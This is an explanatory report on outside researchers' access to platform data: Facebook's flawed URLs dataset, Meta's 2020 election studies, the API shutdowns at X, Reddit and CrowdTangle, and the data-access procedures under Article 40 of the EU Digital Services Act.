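Correcting for noise does not restore the links that Facebook excluded from the dataset under its 100-share minimum. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, measured the effect of that rule by comparing the dataset with records from Nielsen, a market research company that tracked the desktop browsing of a representative panel of Americans. In December 2018, fake news sites received 2.5 percent of the panel's clicks from Facebook but 10 percent of the clicks in Facebook's dataset.

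Most of the difference came from the 100-share rule, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly. The dataset contained 84 percent of the fake news links that the panel had clicked on, but only 23 percent of the non-news links. When Allen and colleagues kept only the panel's links that also appeared in the dataset, the proportion of fake news rose from 2.5 to 7 percent. The remaining gap between 7 and 10 percent might be partly because the panel didn't include mobile phones.

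They published in July 2021. The next month Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report, a public report on the platform's most popular content. Engadget reported that the two did not match and that he told the company. On 10 September Facebook announced that it had omitted US users with no detectable political leaning from the dataset.

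Facebook estimated users' politics from the pages of politicians and media outlets they had liked, so users who had liked none of these pages had no score. Users without a score accounted for roughly half of US users and, according to Fraxanet and colleagues, more than half of the engagement. They were also probably less polarized than the rest. Any study that treated the data as covering all American users described only the more political half.

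Facebook had announced the full dataset on 13 February 2020 (Facebook, 2020), so the omission went unnoticed for almost 19 months. It was hard to detect from the data because the table counted actions and didn't give the number of distinct users, so researchers could not add up the Americans in it and find that half were missing.

Facebook blamed a "technical error" and said its data on other countries was sound. It apologised by email and on a conference call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021), and warned that fixing the data could take weeks because there was so much of it. Persily, who had left Social Science One the year before, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" and said it showed the need for regulation, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

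Beers and colleagues name three earlier studies whose findings might change. Two examined how age and politics relate to viewing, clicking on and sharing misinformation, and the third estimated the political leaning of popular websites' audiences. Allen and colleagues accepted Facebook's offer of early access to the corrected data and reported their rerun analysis in an addendum to their research note (2022). The share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent, the same figure they had got from the panel. The dataset now overstated fake news by a factor of about three instead of four, and their main conclusion did not change. A separate analysis by Facebook staff matched these results.

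The missing users seem to explain the gap that Allen and colleagues found. Evidence of the error was published about six weeks before Facebook announced the mistake, but nobody had recognised it. Their rerun also makes it less likely that Facebook left the users out deliberately, because the error had made its fake news problem look worse than it was.

The noise affected every count in the dataset, but researchers knew its size and could allow for it. Correcting for noise would not have exposed the missing users. A researcher who followed Evans and King's method would have got an unbiased slope and a valid standard error, but only for the users in the dataset. Reproducing the analysis would not have revealed the omission either, since it uses the same table. Buntain told The New York Times that researchers "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data" (*Facebook sent flawed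 data to misinformation researchers*).

Checking the dataset meant comparing it with another source, which Meta discourages in its FAQ. Meta warns, for example, against using CrowdTangle to count how often people publicly shared a link, because CrowdTangle leaves out most ordinary users' posts. This is good advice for anyone who needs an exact count, but Giglietto only needed a public figure that the dataset should have roughly matched.

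## What became of voluntary access after Social Science One?

In early 2020, as outside teams were getting Facebook's full URLs dataset, researchers inside the company asked two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, to help study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Fifteen more academics joined the core team, which could run experiments on the platforms, something Social Science One had never offered. The project was still publishing results in July 2026, but by then most other voluntary routes to platform data had closed or become expensive.

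### The 2020 election studies

The academics chose the questions and designed the studies. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Meta could not block a result, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

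Meta's staff kept control of the raw data. The academics wrote the analysis plans and checked the code, but they could not open individual users' records or load the data onto their own computers, the project's official observer told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta's researchers sometimes shared a screen so the academics could watch how changes to an analysis affected the results. For findings about the whole US platform, which had 231 million monthly users, the academics received only totals.

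The team also preregistered its studies, publicly filing its hypotheses and methods before it had the data, so neither side could look through dozens of measures and report only the ones it liked. This is good practice in any experiment, but it mattered more here because Meta had a large stake in the results.

Facebook recruited participants in August and September 2020 with survey invitations at the top of their feeds. The team assigned people at random to an altered or an ordinary feed, then compared what the two groups saw and how they answered surveys. Most of the changes ran from 24 September to 23 December. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a feed with fewer posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a six-week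 test of removing political ads.

| Change | Participants | What people saw | Political attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less than half as much political news | No significant change, but people knew less news |
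| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded content fell from 54 to 36 percent of the feed | No measurable change |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | No political ads in the feed | No detectable change |

The first of these experiments drew the most attention. Facebook normally uses an algorithm to rank the posts in a feed, and critics had long suspected that it favoured divisive ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of replacing this ranking with a chronological one for some users. These users spent about a fifth less time on the platform. Posts that Facebook's classifier rated as uncivil fell by 43 percent, but content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6 percent of Facebook feeds on average, rose by 68.8 percent. After three months, these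 users did not differ significantly from those with the usual feed in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

These null results are informative because the samples were large. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. But the experiments covered only a few months at the height of a campaign, when opinions are hard to move, and most participants had already used Facebook for years. The experiments could not measure the effects of that earlier use.

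Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarization, though hardly anyone had argued that social media was the only cause. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the four papers, objected to his interpretation.

### "Independence by permission"

The project had an unusual safeguard in Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who watched the teams work for more than 500 hours, read their drafts and emails, and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission".

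Guess, one of the lead academics, said in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that the studies were a successful model. Meta went further in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner agreed that they controlled their analyses and conclusions, but he objected to earlier decisions.

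Meta provided all the funding and kept the raw data. It would not let the academics test new features of their own for reducing polarization, so they could only study versions of Facebook that Meta was willing to build. Meta also limited the project to one country and drew the team from scholars already connected with Social Science One, who were arguably pre-vetted.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The resulting headlines were good for the company. But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a top journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner did not claim to know Meta's motive.

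In Wagner's most worrying example, one team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, since another paper in the project used a different kind. This may have been a misunderstanding, although former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders can't ask precise questions about records they don't know exist, even if they are free to publish the answers.

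### The feed that changed during the experiment

In 2024, a team outside the project found a problem with the chronological-feed study. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison therefore differed from Facebook's usual one, and their paper did not report the changes.

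Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effect in the Facebook URLs dataset. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by factual accuracy, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and counted how often users had viewed links to each. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months. Using NewsGuard's ratings instead gave similar results.

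This is good evidence that Facebook users saw less untrustworthy news during the period, but not proof that the emergency measures were the reason. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that a surge in election misinformation might have inflated the drop. They also measured links to news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources Facebook had repeatedly flagged for misinformation.

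A rough calculation shows how much the measures might have affected the finding. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24 percent and did not affect the chronological feed, they would have lowered the ordinary feed's average by about 13 percent, because they overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the chronological feed would still have contained more untrustworthy content than the ordinary one, but by about 46 percent instead of 69 percent.

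The results on attitudes are harder to adjust. If Facebook's usual algorithm does polarize people, a comparison with a temporarily milder version could miss the effect. But *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), from the same project, reports that cutting untrustworthy content by about 70 percent for some participants did not measurably change their attitudes either. The emergency measures are therefore less likely to have hidden a large effect of misinformation, although the feed may have had other effects.

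The original authors replied that their conclusions stood and that they had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers should not extend the results to other periods. They also pointed to a caveat in their paper that results might have differed with another alternative to the "status quo" algorithm. But this caveat was about the alternative feed, so a reader would still have assumed that Facebook's usual algorithm had stayed much the same.

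Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the research team had not discussed them much. The academics could therefore have reported them. The dispute continued when González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected a charge that projects like theirs had let companies control how researchers coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that outsiders cannot replicate findings that rest on a platform's own classifiers. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, had used an internal Facebook classifier to label users as liberal or conservative.

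An outsider could notice the problem only by knowing that the algorithm had changed and having a second source of data on the same months. Press reports and a congressional investigation of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol had described the measures, but the public still does not know the timing and effects of most of them. Bagchi's team had a second source only because Meta had given it access to the URLs dataset under contract. Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on a study of the 2024 election.

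The project made it possible to reproduce the original analysis by depositing de-identified data with ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan. Researchers with approval from their university's ethics board can analyse the data on the archive's system, to validate the findings or do other research on elections. The archive reviews applications itself and promises a response within two to four weeks. This is an improvement on Social Science One, where a second team needed a contract with Facebook. But as with the missing users in the URLs dataset, rerunning the code on the same data would not have exposed the problem.

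Researchers also can't replicate the experiment now because, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020. Instagram, for instance, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 under pressure from TikTok.

### The Ad Observatory

While the election project was under way, Facebook acted against researchers who had not asked for its permission. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising through a browser extension, installed by thousands of volunteers, that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. The team's leader, Laura Edelson, told Gordon of the Associated Press that the team had used its access to find flaws in Facebook's official library of political ads and to identify misinformation in the ads.

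In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to the platform. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) called the project unauthorised scraping and said Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under its FTC order. The FTC, which allowed exceptions for good-faith research, replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the order had required this, and Facebook had by then acknowledged that it had not. Facebook had also broken a promise to contact the agency first, according to the letter quoted by Fortune (2021).

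Facebook's other objection, that the extension also collected data about people who had not installed it, deserves more weight. Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app had obtained data about tens of millions of users this way. But the NYU researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that they had taken care not to collect names, user IDs or friend lists, and the ads they collected were messages that someone had paid to spread. An outside review of the extension could have determined whether the precautions worked without ending the research.

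Clark recommended Facebook's own dataset on ad targeting instead. It apparently covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen, as Senator Warner's office (2021) noted in a letter to the company. Researchers who study narrowly targeted political messages would want those small ads. Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project* reported that a Princeton team soon abandoned its project with Facebook's official data. In Germany, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended a similar volunteer study of Instagram after Facebook raised privacy concerns, according to Scientific American's *How Facebook Hinders Misinformation Research*.

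Such suspensions also worried AI researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, citing the experience with social media as one reason.

### Charges and closures, 2023–2024

Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) had been the most open of the large platforms. From 2021, approved academics could collect up to 10 million posts a month through a free research track. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in February 2023 it announced the end of free access. Burnat and Davidson report that prices rose to $5,000 a month for 1 million posts, a tenth of the earlier free limit. Many projects stopped, including Botometer, a tool that estimated whether an account was automated.

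Reddit began charging for data access in July 2023, at $0.24 per 1,000 requests. More than 8,500 of its forums temporarily closed in protest. Burnat and Davidson estimate that a typical research project making 50 million requests a year would pay about $12,000. This may overstate the problem, because they also list a free allowance of 100 requests a minute, which adds up to over 52 million a year if used nonstop. The loss of Pushshift, an archive that had let researchers search years of old Reddit posts, was probably worse, because researchers can't replace that archive by slowly collecting new posts.

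Meta shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the next US presidential election. Academics and journalists had used it to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading fastest. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, makes an important improvement by showing how many times people viewed a post, whereas CrowdTangle mostly showed only reactions, comments and shares. But Meta gives access only to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, which excludes most newsrooms.

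| Route | What outsiders could measure before | What they could measure after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ad Observatory, 2021 | Ads that volunteers saw on Facebook, and the stated reasons for showing them | Ads in Facebook's library; official targeting data with the limits above |
| Twitter/X, 2023 | Up to 10 million posts a month, free for approved academics | Up to 1 million posts a month for $5,000 |
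| Reddit, 2023 | Current posts with no cap on requests, and old ones through Pushshift | Current posts within the free allowance or for a fee; no Pushshift |
| CrowdTangle, 2024 | Public posts and the reactions to them | Public posts, reactions and views, for a narrower group of users |

At the end of 2024, X still offered academics no special terms. It had announced a research interface that January but had given no launch date, and the EU later penalised the company partly for denying researchers data. Meta's Content Library was free to approved applicants and remains in use, but its terms make results awkward to check. *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia*, a 2026 paper based on its data, does not redistribute the posts and refers anyone who wants them to Meta's application process. As with Social Science One, a second team needs its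 own approval, and posts that users have since deleted may no longer be available.

### How far do the companies' reasons go?

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in 2023 that the company should not give its data to the largest AI developers for free. This explains the timing well, because ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and made the value of text clear. Reddit went on to license its posts to Google and OpenAI. Musk first blamed bots that abused Twitter's free interface, and later complained that AI companies were scraping the site. Twitter was also short of money after he bought it, so cost is a plausible reason too.

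None of this explains why academics lost their free access along with everyone else. Twitter already approved academics through a separate process and could have added a contract that banned AI training. Privacy can't be the main reason at X or Reddit either, because both kept selling the same public posts to paying customers.

Another explanation, from Burnat and Davidson, is that platforms restrict access as they come to rely more on AI. They match each restriction from 2018 to 2024 with an AI product or feature that the same company introduced within about six months. This is weak evidence, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any date would have one nearby. At least one match is also wrong, since it pairs X's charges of February 2023 with its chatbot Grok, which came out that November. Burnat and Davidson also observe that all four platforms they studied still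 gave commercial partners extensive access, which is more telling.

Meta's case is more mixed. It presented the Content Library as a fuller source than CrowdTangle and as a way to meet new legal duties in the EU, and the view counts support the first claim. On the Ad Observatory, its legal argument was wrong and its privacy argument was at most partly right. *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, a Tech Policy Press commentary by someone who had discussed the issue with Facebook employees for years, concluded that the company also weighed what research might do to its reputation and finances. That seems likely for a listed company, and it is why researchers could not count on access that depended on Meta's goodwill.

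Some researchers have since run feed experiments without the platform's involvement. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes one in which Piccardi and colleagues reordered the posts in participants' feeds and changed how people felt about the opposing party. PsyPost reported that another team, which included Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics, experimented on X without the company's involvement and found that its algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right. The team suspected that earlier studies had found no effect from switching an algorithm off because its initial influence on people lasts. If so, the 2020 experiments took their measurements too late to detect that influence. These methods don't require the platform's permission, but they cover only people who agree to take part, so researchers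 still need the platform's records to study what everyone else saw.

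## What does Article 40 of the Digital Services Act require?

Under the partnerships and interfaces described so far, the company decided how much of its data outsiders could see. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes most of that decision away from the largest services. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These include services from Meta, Google and TikTok and, since August 2026, ChatGPT (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

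The DSA entered into force in November 2022, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until late October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. A delegated act fills in the details of a law. This one mostly sets out who must do what, and by when, before a researcher gets any data.

### Three routes

Article 40 creates separate routes to platform data for regulators, for researchers who need non-public data, and for researchers who need only public data (text available in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*).

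Paragraphs 1 to 3 cover access by regulators. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator (the national DSA enforcer) in the country where a company has its EU base can demand any data they need to check whether the company is obeying the DSA. They can also make the company explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. Regulators may use this data only to check compliance, so they can't pass it on to researchers. The delegated act sets no rules for this kind of access.

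Paragraph 12 covers data already visible in the service's public interface, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where this is technically possible. Paragraph 12 doesn't require them to be affiliated with a research organisation, although the Dutch coordinator's guidance, ACM's *Vetted researchers*, lists this as a condition for public data. The Commission's decision against X also confirmed that platforms can't refuse researchers access because of their affiliation, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

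Paragraph 4 covers everything else, including what the Weizenbaum Institute calls "clearly non-public data", such as the history of what a service recommended to each user. Researchers apply to a coordinator, and if they pass its tests they become "vetted researchers" for one project. The company has no part in this decision. The coordinator then sends the company a legally binding "reasoned request" for the data. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of these cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

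### What the research may be about

Vetted researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures that companies take against them. A systemic risk is a society-wide harm that a very large service may cause or spread. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) group the risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
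- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Article 40 joins the study of risks and the study of countermeasures with "and", which could mean that every project must do both. The centre, which is part of the Commission, reads it as "and/or".

These headings cover much of what social media researchers want to study. They also allow questions that Social Science One told applicants to avoid in its first call for proposals, such as how a company's own product decisions affect users. But a project that used the same records to test a general theory of how friendships form would probably not qualify, however good it was. During the consultation on the delegated act, EDMO Ireland, a group that studies disinformation, published comments asking the Commission to allow wider research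 on society. The final text still limits access to research on systemic risks and the measures against them.

### The tests for researchers

Every member of a team must meet the conditions in paragraph 8 of Article 40.

| Test | What the applicant has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Research affiliation | A job at, or another formal link with, a non-profit or public-interest research organisation |
| Commercial independence | No commercial interests relevant to the project |
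| Disclosed funding | Who is paying, how much and for how long |
| Data security | The risks of holding this data, and the safeguards against them |
| Necessity and proportionality | Why the project needs this data, in this detail, for this period |
| Permitted purpose | How the project will contribute to the study of systemic risks or countermeasures |
| Free publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time |

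Some civil society groups count as research organisations, but only if they do scientific research. Most journalists will therefore need the public-data route.

The commercial independence requirement is stricter than the conflict-of-interest rules at most journals, which usually let authors publish if they declare an interest. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), the Irish regulator's answers for applicants, says that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. The Dutch regulator's examples include owning shares in the company and having a relative among its senior staff. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who once took a research grant from the platform. The Irish document includes this question, but the answer only restates the general rule.

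Meeting the necessity test can also take a lot of work. If the data is available elsewhere, applicants must explain why they can't use the other source, for example because it is unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that researchers may therefore have to test the quality of a platform's existing API before they can request better data. Anyone who requests personal data must also name a legal basis under the GDPR and show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data.

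### A request for exposure logs

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether a video app's recommender system, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees next, steers teenagers towards videos that promote extreme dieting. The company that runs the app has its EU base in Ireland. The team needs to know what the app showed to the same teenager over several weeks, so it wants exposure logs rather than total view counts. One row might record that user 7731, aged 16, got video 902 as the seventh item in the feed at 18:05 on 12 May and watched 40 seconds of it.

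The team starts with the company's data catalogue. Every designated company must publish one describing the data that researchers can request, how it is structured, and how the company suggests giving access to it. The company must keep the catalogue up to date, particularly with data on the risks it has identified in its yearly assessments. This partly solves a problem from Meta's 2020 election project, in which academics didn't know that they could have had network data. But the company doesn't have to list everything. Researchers may request unlisted data, though they first have to work out that it exists.

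Companies may also argue about what counts as data. Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) observes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and argues that companies exploit this by reading it as ready-made sets of anonymised totals. The European Commission's examples go beyond such totals to include individual users' exposure histories, their networks of contacts, the results of experiments on new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. These examples come from the delegated act's preamble, which guides how authorities read the rules but doesn't create duties by itself. Even so, a company that refused on principle to share exposure histories would have a weak case.

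The team then files its application through the DSA data access portal, an EU website. Each application can cover only one company, so a team comparing two rival apps would need to file two. The table shows the next steps and the longest each should take.

| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The Dutch coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland | No separate limit |
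| The Irish coordinator sends the company a reasoned request, or tells the team why it won't | 80 working days from filing |
| The company may ask for changes to the request | 15 days from receiving it |
| The Irish coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company may ask for mediation | 5 working days from that decision |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the company's request for mediation |
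| Mediation ends | 40 working days from its start |
| The company gives the team access | Date set in the reasoned request |
| The company confirms this to the Irish coordinator | 3 working days |

If the company uses every step, the stages up to the end of mediation take about 33 weeks, well under the twenty months that researchers waited for Facebook's full URLs dataset. However, the Irish coordinator can extend its first deadline if it gives reasons and a new date, and the rules set no maximum for the extension.

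The Dutch team could skip the first step by applying directly to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. It encourages researchers to apply through their home coordinator because it expects so many applications, but the home coordinator's view is only advisory. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague through the Dutch coordinator for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but Irish law governed the whole procedure, and the decision came from Ireland on 19 February 2026.

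The application was rejected, partly because the applicants, who worked full time at universities, had not proved their status as researchers. Their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. The Dutch coordinator, which gives advice, accepts documents in Dutch or English, but the Irish coordinator, which makes the decision, accepts English or Irish and so would not accept an employment contract in Dutch.

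If the diet study's application succeeds, the company will receive a reasoned request specifying what data to provide, by what date, how the researchers will access it, and when access will end. The company must also supply whatever the researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and change logs. The logs could be very important if the company altered its recommender halfway through the study period, as Facebook did during the 2020 election experiments.

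### Transfer or secure environment?

The company can either send the researchers a copy of the data or let them analyse it in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they can't remove the data. The company or a third party can run this system. The Irish coordinator decides case by case which method to use, and doesn't have to follow the suggestions in the company's catalogue or the researchers' application.

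The coordinator weighs how sensitive the data is against what the research needs. It looks at the team's security measures, its training, its plans for storing and destroying the data, and any contract the two sides have proposed. It can also consult the data protection authorities. Exposure logs on 16-year-olds would probably end up in a secure environment, since a list of everything a teenager watched could reveal an illness or their sexuality even without a name. A table of monthly totals for each video could more easily go to the researchers as a file.

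Whoever runs a secure environment must document that each researcher has a personal login and can reach only the approved data, and that the environment records all access and has enough computing power for the project. Social Science One's researchers also worked on a monitored system, but Facebook ran it and set the terms. Under the delegated act, a company may not restrict standard analysis software, or require researchers to delete or refresh the data, in ways that could hinder the research unless the coordinator has included the restriction or requirement in the request. Facebook's contract gave it a right to read drafts before publication, which neither the delegated act nor Article 40 gives companies. An agreement between the two sides could perhaps still include that right, since the coordinator may take non-disclosure agreements into account.

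The choice also affects how well researchers can check the data. Fabio Giglietto compared Facebook's dataset with another source, which led Facebook to discover that the dataset was missing US users. The diet team might want to compare its data with viewing histories that volunteers had downloaded and donated. This is easy with a copy on the university's own server, but in a secure environment someone has to let the outside data in. The European Commission's act requires the environment to let researchers meet their objectives, so the team should include the comparison in its application.

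### Trade secrets and security

A company that receives a reasoned request can ask the coordinator to change it only if the company doesn't have the data, or if giving access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In both cases, the company must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research.

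Suppose the exposure logs include the score that the recommender gave to each video. The company objects that a competitor with millions of these scores could work out its ranking formula, and offers to supply the order of the videos instead. The Irish coordinator has to consider whether the company has backed up its claim, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how far the access conditions already prevent it. The objection is fairly strong if the team would receive the scores in a file, but much weaker if they never leave a secure environment. The team may not need the scores if it only wants to know what teenagers saw.

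Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not "automatically" justify refusing access, but they may justify changing how the company provides it. The word "automatically" leaves companies some room to argue that no safeguard would be enough. However, they have to convince a regulator, whereas Facebook could make the decision itself.

The company cannot object to a request on the grounds of users' privacy. The coordinator has to deal with privacy earlier, when it assesses the application and chooses the access method. This is a big change from Social Science One, where Facebook argued for months that the GDPR might forbid it to share data. According to the preamble to the delegated act, Article 40 legally obliges companies to share the data specified in the request, and such an obligation is a valid basis for processing personal data under the GDPR. Article 40 therefore compels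 companies to share data, as Persily and Tucker had called for, but does not grant the legal immunity they also wanted, since companies must still follow the GDPR when they hand over the data.

A company's claim that the data doesn't exist may be harder to overcome. The coordinator can check whether the company has justified the claim, and whether the problem is permanent or temporary. But neither Article 40 nor the delegated act requires a company to keep records so that researchers can study them. If the video app deletes its exposure logs after 60 days, a team that applies in June for data from February will get nothing, and the company won't have broken these rules.

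The Irish coordinator decides on all these objections and may consult independent experts first. A company that disagrees with the decision can propose mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator can decline, and the decision stands if the two sides don't agree. In its comments, EDMO Ireland asked for researchers to be able to start mediation too. Under the final act, only companies can request it, though the coordinator can invite researchers to join.

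Companies can also go to court. A company that thinks the researchers are entitled to no data at all may need to quickly challenge the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. If a company fails to deliver the data, enforcement is ultimately up to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) confirms. If researchers stop meeting the conditions, for instance by taking a job at a rival app, the coordinator must end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

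### A second team

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act contains a procedure for checking another team's study. A coordinator vets particular people for a particular project, and Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may not share the data with anyone outside the application, including peer reviewers. Even the original team needs a new application to add a member, extend its access or use the same data for another project.

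Suppose the Dutch team reports that the app steers teenagers towards extreme dieting, and a team in Spain doubts it. The Spanish team must file its own application, pass every test, show that its project serves a permitted purpose and wait up to 80 working days for a decision. Checking a published claim about teenagers' health ought to qualify, because an error would mislead people about the risk, but the rules don't mention repeating earlier studies.

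The Spanish team would at least know what data to request, because a coordinator that sends a reasoned request must publish an overview of it on the portal. The overview gives the research topic, the company, a description of the data and the method of access. The team could copy the description into its own application, which makes replication with logs from a later period fairly straightforward.

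Reproduction is harder because a second team may not be able to get the same rows. The Dutch team's access ends on a fixed date, and the rules don't require anyone to preserve the data it used. The company would have to extract the logs again, perhaps after some users had closed their accounts or some logs had expired. If the two teams then got different results, they might not be able to tell whether the first had made a mistake or the data had changed. The rules also don't require the Dutch team to publish its code, only its results.

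One partial solution is to name the checkers in the first application. An application can include any number of researchers, so the Dutch team could add a few colleagues from elsewhere just to rerun the analysis while access lasts. These colleagues would have to pass the same tests and would be less independent than critics who came forward after publication. For very sensitive data, Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the research community may need new forms of peer review.

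Regulators are better placed than a second research team to notice that a company has left out data, as Facebook did with half of its US users. Under paragraph 1, the Irish coordinator or the Commission could demand the company's own records and compare them with what the researchers received, but Article 40 does not require this.

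## How has Article 40 worked in practice?

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data, and their records are very different. Companies have had to share public data since 2023, and many teams have received some, though often late or with large gaps. The route to non-public data opened in late October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 no national coordinator had approved an application.

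### How often do companies refuse public data?

There seems to be no official count of applications for public data, so the available figures come from several sources. WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026) gives numbers from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that collects researchers' reports of how their applications went. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, asked researchers about their experiences for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The European Commission examined X's own records, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports one of the figures.

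| Who counted | What they counted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSA40 Collaboratory | 46 applications, up to July 2026 | 20 approved, 14 rejected |
| Coimisiún na Meán | 27 researchers who had used a company's access programme | 2 got all the data they requested, 16 got part, 9 got none |
| European Commission | X's acceptance rate in May 2024 | 4.7 percent |
| TikTok | EU applications in the second half of 2025 | 130 approved; rejections not given |

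The outcomes in the Collaboratory's records differ widely between companies. X made 11 of the 14 rejections, while TikTok gave 11 of the 20 approvals. The project's coordinator, L. K. Seiling, believes the true rejection rate is higher because researchers report voluntarily. It could also be lower, since rejected researchers have more reason to report. The records cover only a small share of applications. TikTok approved 130 in six months, ten times the 13 TikTok applications that the Collaboratory has on record.

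Nobody seems to have published an average waiting time, but according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers commonly report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Figures on refusals also exclude researchers who never applied. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) reports researchers' reasons for not applying to particular programmes. Of 30 answers about Meta's Content Library, 12 cited a problematic application process and 6 cited not knowing that they could apply.

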